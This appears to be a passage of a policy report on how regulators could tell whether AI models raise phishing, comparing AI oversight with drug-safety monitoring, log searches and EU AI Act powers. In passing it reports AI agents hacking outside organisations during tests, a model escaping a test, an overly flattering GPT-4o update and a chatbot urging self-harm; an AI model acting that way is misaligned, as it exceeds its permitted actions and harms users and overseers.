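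The release of a model doesn't easily explain Proofpoint's regional figures. If Europe accounted for more than a seventh of worldwide detections at the start, then detections in the rest of the world must have fallen for the total to rise only 1.5-fold. A model available in most countries wouldn't normally have such different effects across regions. AI could help fraudsters write in languages they don't speak, which might affect Europe more, but detections rose more steeply in the English-speaking UK than in Europe as a whole. A few large campaigns or a change in Proofpoint's customers seem more likely causes.

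Regional differences can also be larger than the effect of AI in the university experiment. European users clicked on 8.3 of every 100 threat messages delivered, compared with 2.0 worldwide.

Any rise in phishing could also come from ready-made phishing kits rather than AI. Nearly 90% of high-volume phishing campaigns used these kits, according to Barracuda's 2026 findings as reported by the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV.

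Daniel Blackford, who leads threat research at Proofpoint, told reporters in November 2026 that attackers had widely adopted AI in the previous six to eight months. His account helps show how attackers work, but not how much AI has increased phishing.

### How complaints could fall while AI use rose

The simplest explanation is substitution, and Hao and colleagues found evidence of it. Attackers used AI to polish their wording and produce several versions of the same message, and AI-written emails conveyed about as much urgency as human-written ones. Wei Hao, the lead author, said attackers are mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

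Suppose the number of emails stays the same and AI takes over writing a share, s, of them. If each AI-written email claims k times as many victims as the email it replaces, then

**victims after / victims before = (1 − s) + s × k**

The table combines the AI shares from the email study with the click rates from the university experiment, on the assumption that the number of victims rises in proportion to clicks.

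| Scenario | AI share (s) | Relative success (k) | Change in victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic emails, with AI's share of spam | 51% | 0.9 | −5% |
| Personalised emails, with AI's share of business email compromise | 14% | 1.8 | +11% |
| The same, with the experiment's overall ratio | 14% | 2.6 | +22% |

AI could write half of all generic emails without adding any victims, while a 14% share could add quite a few if the emails were personalised, so a regulator can learn little about harm from the AI share alone. The regulator would most need to know how many of the AI-written emails that criminals send are personalised, but nobody has measured this. These scenarios also leave out that cheap AI writing may lead fraudsters to send more emails.

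Business email compromise is the best real case for checking this, because both the FBI and the email study cover it. Complaints rose by 3,279 between 2023 and 2025. If 14% of the 2025 complaints involved AI-written emails, that would be about 3,470, enough to account for the whole rise, though this alone doesn't establish that AI added victims.

The year-by-year figures don't support that reading. Complaints of business email compromise were flat in 2024, while AI's share was generally growing. The entire rise came in 2025, when they grew by 15.5%. Complaints of all kinds grew by 17.3% that year, so business email compromise fell slightly as a share of the total. The average loss per complaint also fell by about 10% over the two years, from $137,000 to $123,000. This fits substitution better than a surge caused by AI, although AI may also have raised some of the other complaints in the comparison.

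Substitution can explain why AI's rise didn't increase complaints, but not why phishing complaints fell by more than a third. Three other explanations for the drop each fit the data only in part.

Better filtering may mean that fewer phishing emails reach people. Filters built on language models look promising. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026), one model caught 97.25% of phishing emails in the larger dataset with no false alarms. But when Czybik and colleagues tried the university's commercial filter on their emails, it flagged only one of 3,949. If better filtering were the main cause, one would also expect business email compromise to have fallen in 2024, but it didn't.

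People may have stopped telling the FBI about phishing emails that cost them nothing. That would lower the number of complaints without lowering total losses, which fits the jump in the average loss. But it can't explain why total losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. Either phishing became more costly, the FBI began classifying costlier cases as phishing, or a few very large cases raised the total. It would help to distinguish these explanations if the FBI published the number of complaints in each range of losses.

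Fraudsters may have moved from phishing to other kinds of fraud, or the FBI may have classified similar complaints differently. Government impersonation complaints more than doubled and investment fraud complaints rose by 84%. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, also forecasts that this kind of deception will keep spreading beyond email to phone calls and messaging. But much of the fall in phishing complaints came too early to be explained this way. Phishing fell mostly in 2024, while government impersonation rose mostly in 2025. In 2024, phishing complaints fell by about 105,000 and all the other listed types together rose by about 66,000, more than half of it extortion. Even if all those additional complaints would once have counted as phishing, they would explain only 62% of that year's fall.

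The timing also shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on before-and-after comparisons. Complaints fell most in 2024, the year AI's share of spam jumped, so such a comparison would suggest that the models of early 2024 cut phishing by a third.

### Which claims hold

Regulators can safely say that criminals now use AI to write much more of their email. Three AI-text detectors all show the increase, researchers checked the detectors against emails from before ChatGPT, and AI companies have caught fraudsters using their models. But AI writing is also spreading in email as a whole, according to an analysis by the email-security company Mimecast, so regulators shouldn't treat the increase as peculiar to crime.

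There is also weaker evidence that personalised AI emails get more clicks than generic ones. It comes from one large experiment at one university, where the effect was probably smaller than the paper's headline figure.

The evidence doesn't show that AI has raised the total amount of phishing, and the best public count of complaints fell. AI may still be causing harm, because complaints might have fallen further without it, and the growth in losses has yet to be explained.

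These data don't support the claim that a named model raised total phishing. The FBI publishes annual totals, which give only three points for testing whether phishing changed after a model's release. Monthly figures wouldn't help much. The FBI received about 16,000 phishing complaints a month in 2024 and 2025. The earlier calculation of detectable rises used that volume and found that a model used in 5% of attacks would have almost no visible effect.

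About 67 complaints a month are labelled as AI phishing, for all models combined. If a tenth of those named one particular model, that would be about seven a month, and many would be guesses by people who had only seen the email.

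## Confirming a signal and deciding what to do

Regulators can't tell from a handful of uncertain complaints a month whether a model is adding victims. Drug regulators often start with evidence no better than that. They read the individual cases, and if they still suspect the drug, they check records that show who took it and who didn't.

### How a drug signal becomes a finding

Case review alone is sometimes nearly enough to confirm a signal. In 1961 doctors in Australia and Germany linked thalidomide, a sedative, to babies born with severely shortened limbs. The defect was so rare that a few cases among mothers who had taken the same drug were hard to explain any other way.

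For more common harms, the FDA can use Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that keep their own records in the same format. The FDA sends them a program that might, for example, find everyone who started a certain drug and count those who went to hospital with a bleed. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and generally returns only totals, so patients' records stay where they are.

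After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, drew few reports because doctors already knew it caused bleeding. When the FDA compared new users of the two drugs in Sentinel's pilot version, those on dabigatran did not bleed more often. The agency later studied about 134,000 Medicare patients and adjusted for differences between the two groups. Dabigatran users had 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and gut, but fewer deaths and about two-thirds fewer bleeds inside the skull. Counting everyone who took each drug removed the bias from uneven reporting, but the FDA found the extra gut bleeding only in the better-adjusted comparison.

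### What rofecoxib shows about common harms

The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. The decisive evidence came from trials, not spontaneous reports. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. A later trial ruled that explanation out by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.50 clotting events, mainly heart attacks and strokes, per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on the placebo.

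The relative risk was therefore 1.92. The share of users' cases that a product caused is

**(relative risk − 1) / relative risk**

For rofecoxib this is 48%. Even with the risk nearly doubled, about half the patients who had a heart attack on the drug would have had one anyway, and doctors could not tell which ones. The table compares these heart attacks with an invented rare skin reaction among 100,000 people who take a drug for a year. The reporting shares are also invented.

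| | Clotting events | Rare skin reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the drug | 780 | 0.1 |
| Cases with the drug | 1,500 | 10 |
| Share of cases the drug caused | 48% | 99% |
| Share of cases that doctors report | 1% | 50% |
| Reports expected without the drug | 8 | 0.05 |
| Reports with the drug | 15 | 5 |

The drug causes 720 extra clotting events and only about ten skin reactions, yet the five skin reports are much stronger evidence. Doctors are also less likely to report heart attacks, because when a 65-year-old has one, they rarely suspect a painkiller.

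AI harms divide in the same way.

| Harm | Common without the model? | What a few good reports can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and hacks another organisation | Almost unheard of | That it happened, and which model did it |
| A chatbot urges a user to self-harm | The conversation is rare, but suicide is not | That the model wrote the messages, not that suicides rose |
| Fraud with a relative's cloned voice | Increasingly common | That AI was probably involved, but not which tool |
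| Hiring software rejects people unfairly | Rejection is common | Very little |
| Phishing | Very common | Very little |

Phishing is in the same position as heart attacks, so a regulator that suspects a model of increasing it needs something like Sentinel.

### Searching the developer's logs

The nearest equivalent is a search of the developer's logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs, along with the time, an anonymised user identifier and the model involved, and keep a log of what changed in each version. Before anyone looked at the data, the regulator would write a protocol specifying the pattern to search for, such as requests to write a message posing as a bank, and the versions and dates to compare. The protocol would also require the number of conversations with each version and commit the regulator and the developer to publishing the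 result, whatever it was.

The results then need to be matched to reports. Suppose banks supply a random sample of 500 phishing emails that cost customers money in the three months before a release, and another 500 from the three months after. The developer searches its logs for each text, allowing for small edits, and finds 20 from the first sample and 60 from the second.

The regulator can test how well the search works by planting emails. Its staff use ordinary-looking accounts to write phishing emails with each version of the model, edit them as a fraudster would, and add them to the list along with emails older than the model. If the developer finds 80 of the 100 planted emails from each version and none of the older ones, the search catches about 80% of true matches. Correcting for the missed emails gives counts of 25 and 75, so the model wrote 5% of the emails before the release and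 15% after it.

Suppose banks recorded 10,000 phishing cases before the release and 11,000 after, with the model's cases rising from 500 to 1,650 and all others falling from 9,500 to 9,350. If phishing by other means would have stayed level without the release, little of the increase in the model's cases came from replacing other tools. If the total had stayed at 10,000, the same log result would have meant that the model was mostly replacing other tools.

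**Retention.** Companies may delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. If a fraudster uses a model to write an email in February and the victim reports it in May, the log has probably been deleted. Most of the older logs that remain are conversations the company's own detectors flagged, so they can't be compared across versions if the detectors changed. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer when an investigation becomes necessary, but that is too late for harms that surface slowly. A regulator could ask developers to preserve a random sample of conversations from each release, or to run the search every month and keep only the counts.

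**Privacy.** As in Sentinel, the conversations can stay with the company while the regulator receives only totals. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible, though this gives investigators less information. Even a total could identify a person if the count is only one or two.

A developer searching its own logs has a conflict of interest because it may face a fine or a lawsuit over what it finds, whereas an insurer that runs a Sentinel query has little stake in whether the drug is safe. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Planted emails would reveal a careless search but not the deletion of inconvenient logs. This is one reason to adopt Sidhu and colleagues' recommendation that any tampering with logs be detectable. An independent examiner could also rerun part of the search on the company's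 premises.

Some companies may not be ready for such requests. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing the downstream use or output of their systems. The companies may do more in private.

### What regulators can demand

The EU has the strongest powers. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to assess compliance, with fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk.

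Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include access to source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

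These powers are tied to compliance and systemic risk, so a request about phishing would need a link to compliance or systemic risk. It is also unclear whether access to the hosting computers includes users' conversations, because the regulation concerns tests of the model. A request for counts under Article 91 looks safer. Staffing is another limit, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

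The Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered subjects including "monitoring how models are used".

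On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. That doubt wouldn't apply to phishing with a model already on sale.

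Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on others' models. These could help the office check a developer's answers.

American states have more limited powers. The frontier-AI laws in California and New York require developers to report certain catastrophic incidents, but neither appears to let the state order a log search about ordinary fraud. State attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate unfair business practices. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can also order companies to answer questions, and in September 2025 it asked seven companies how they monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The California expert group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, suggests that existing powers may be enough to address some risks that adverse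 event reports uncover, and that reviewing those powers would show where new ones are needed.

### Weighing a false alarm against delay

A regulator that acts on a false signal takes a useful tool from honest users or makes the tool worse, but waiting when the signal is true lets more people come to harm. The right choice depends on how likely the signal is to be true and how much harm each mistake would do.

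The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a new model version stands out in phishing reports. If the signal is real, the version adds $2 million in losses a month for 12 months, or $24 million in total. The regulator has four options.

- **Do nothing.** This costs $24 million if the signal is true and nothing if it is false.
- **Request a log search.** The search costs $0.2 million and takes two months. If it confirms the signal, the provider tightens its safeguards for $3 million, which stops the extra losses. With the $4 million lost in the meantime, the total is $7.2 million if the signal is true and $0.2 million if it is false.
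- **Order tighter safeguards now.** This costs $3 million either way, partly because the model refuses more honest requests.
- **Withdraw the version now.** This stops the losses but costs honest users $30 million either way.

The expected cost of each option, in millions of dollars, depends on the probability that the signal is true.

| Probability that the signal is true | Do nothing | Log search | Safeguards now | Withdraw now |
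|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.24** | 0.27 | 3 | 30 |
| 3% | 0.72 | **0.41** | 3 | 30 |
| 10% | 2.4 | **0.9** | 3 | 30 |
| 50% | 12 | 3.7 | **3** | 30 |
| 90% | 21.6 | 6.5 | **3** | 30 |

The log search is the cheapest option when the probability is between about 1.2% and 40%. European drug monitoring gives a rough idea of what the probability might be for a weak signal. About 3% of the potential signals that European Medicines Agency staff reviewed in 2025 reached the safety committee as confirmed signals. A probability of 3% would justify a data request but not an order to change the model.

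The search would be worthwhile even if it missed 30% of true signals. At a 10% probability, its expected cost would rise from $0.9 million to $1.4 million, still well below the $2.4 million cost of doing nothing.

Withdrawal is never the best option here, even if the signal is certainly true, because tighter safeguards solve the problem at a tenth of the cost. Suppose instead that no safeguard worked and the regulator could only withdraw the model, either now or after the search. With a 10% probability that the signal is true, withdrawing now would be better only if the harm exceeded about $137 million a month, nearly 70 times the figure in the example. If four-fifths of the fraud would move to other models, that threshold would be five times as high.

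That threshold is easier to reach when the harm is lethal. American agencies typically value a life saved at around $13 million, so 11 extra deaths a month would justify immediate withdrawal at a 10% chance that the model was causing them, if no safeguard worked and the deaths would not happen with another model.

### Who declares how serious a harm has become

A regulator can't make this calculation for every kind of harm, so it needs a way to choose which kinds to examine. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases, based on how health agencies describe epidemics.

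| Phase | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents observed, perhaps because nobody can detect them | Passive scanning |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, few relative to use | Passive scanning |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Investigate immediately |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate | Investigate immediately |
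| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely | Maintain controls and watch for relapse |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents | Maintain controls and watch for relapse |

The first four responses come from the paper. The last two follow from its warning that a harm can return to an earlier phase when a safeguard stops working. The phases describe a kind of harm, such as deepfake fraud, rather than a particular model, so a regulator can use them to decide which harms deserve log searches but not to identify the model responsible.

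Abraham and colleagues insist that experts, not a statistical model, should declare the phase. Their software, using news reports alone, agreed with California's collision records barely more often than chance. In their deepfake study, the six-phase rules classified the period since March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", but the team called it "endemic, unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure reduced the risk at a structural level. That changed the response from watching to investigating.

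The same episode supports the main objection, that outsiders can't easily check an expert panel. Another panel might have kept the original label, and the paper calls the boundaries between phases "interpretive". The team did not ask an independent panel to repeat its self-driving analysis either. In the FDA study, the experts who graded drug reports often disagreed.

A regulator could test panels before relying on them. Two panels could classify the same harm separately and publish their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. For harms with a mandatory record, the organisers could withhold the record until the panels had voted. If the panels disagreed, the regulator could use their range of estimates in the cost calculation and see whether the best option changed.

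Abraham and colleagues leave the thresholds for action to future research. They suggest that the thresholds should balance the social consequences of false alarms and missed harms, and could differ between regulators and civil society groups.

### Remedies for hosted models and open weights

A provider can change a hosted model, one that runs on its own computers, for every user at once.

| Remedy | What the provider does | Weakness against phishing |
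|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Trains the model to refuse, or filters requests and answers | Fraudsters disguise requests as marketing |
| Access limits | Checks identities, caps use, bans accounts | Fraudsters buy or steal other accounts |
| Rollback | Restores the previous version | The previous version may be almost as useful for fraud |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model | Fraudsters switch to another model |

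A rollback is useful when nobody knows what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues describe how OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was overly flattering, then thought the cause might be a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. The company could restore the old version without working out which change had caused the problem. A provider that keeps the old version running during a gradual release can roll back quickly.

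*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request safeguards when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or make a provider's own promises binding. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman mentioned recall in September as an option for extreme cases. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if the provider appears to have broken the Act, so evidence that the model raises harm would not be enough on its own.

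None of this works once a developer has released a model's weights openly. A regulator could have the official download page taken down and tell cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but copies on private computers would keep working, and fraudsters would be the least likely to delete theirs. Abraham and colleagues contrast deepfake tools with Uber's self-driving cars, which the company stopped operating after a fatal crash in 2018. Uber's cars were identifiable and ran under government permits, whereas programmers had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority could act.

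The log search was worthwhile because the provider could fix the model if the search confirmed the signal. With open weights there are no central logs to search, and even a confirmed signal wouldn't stop the losses, although it could help banks and email companies adjust their defences. The low-effort checks therefore have to come before the release, while the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it.
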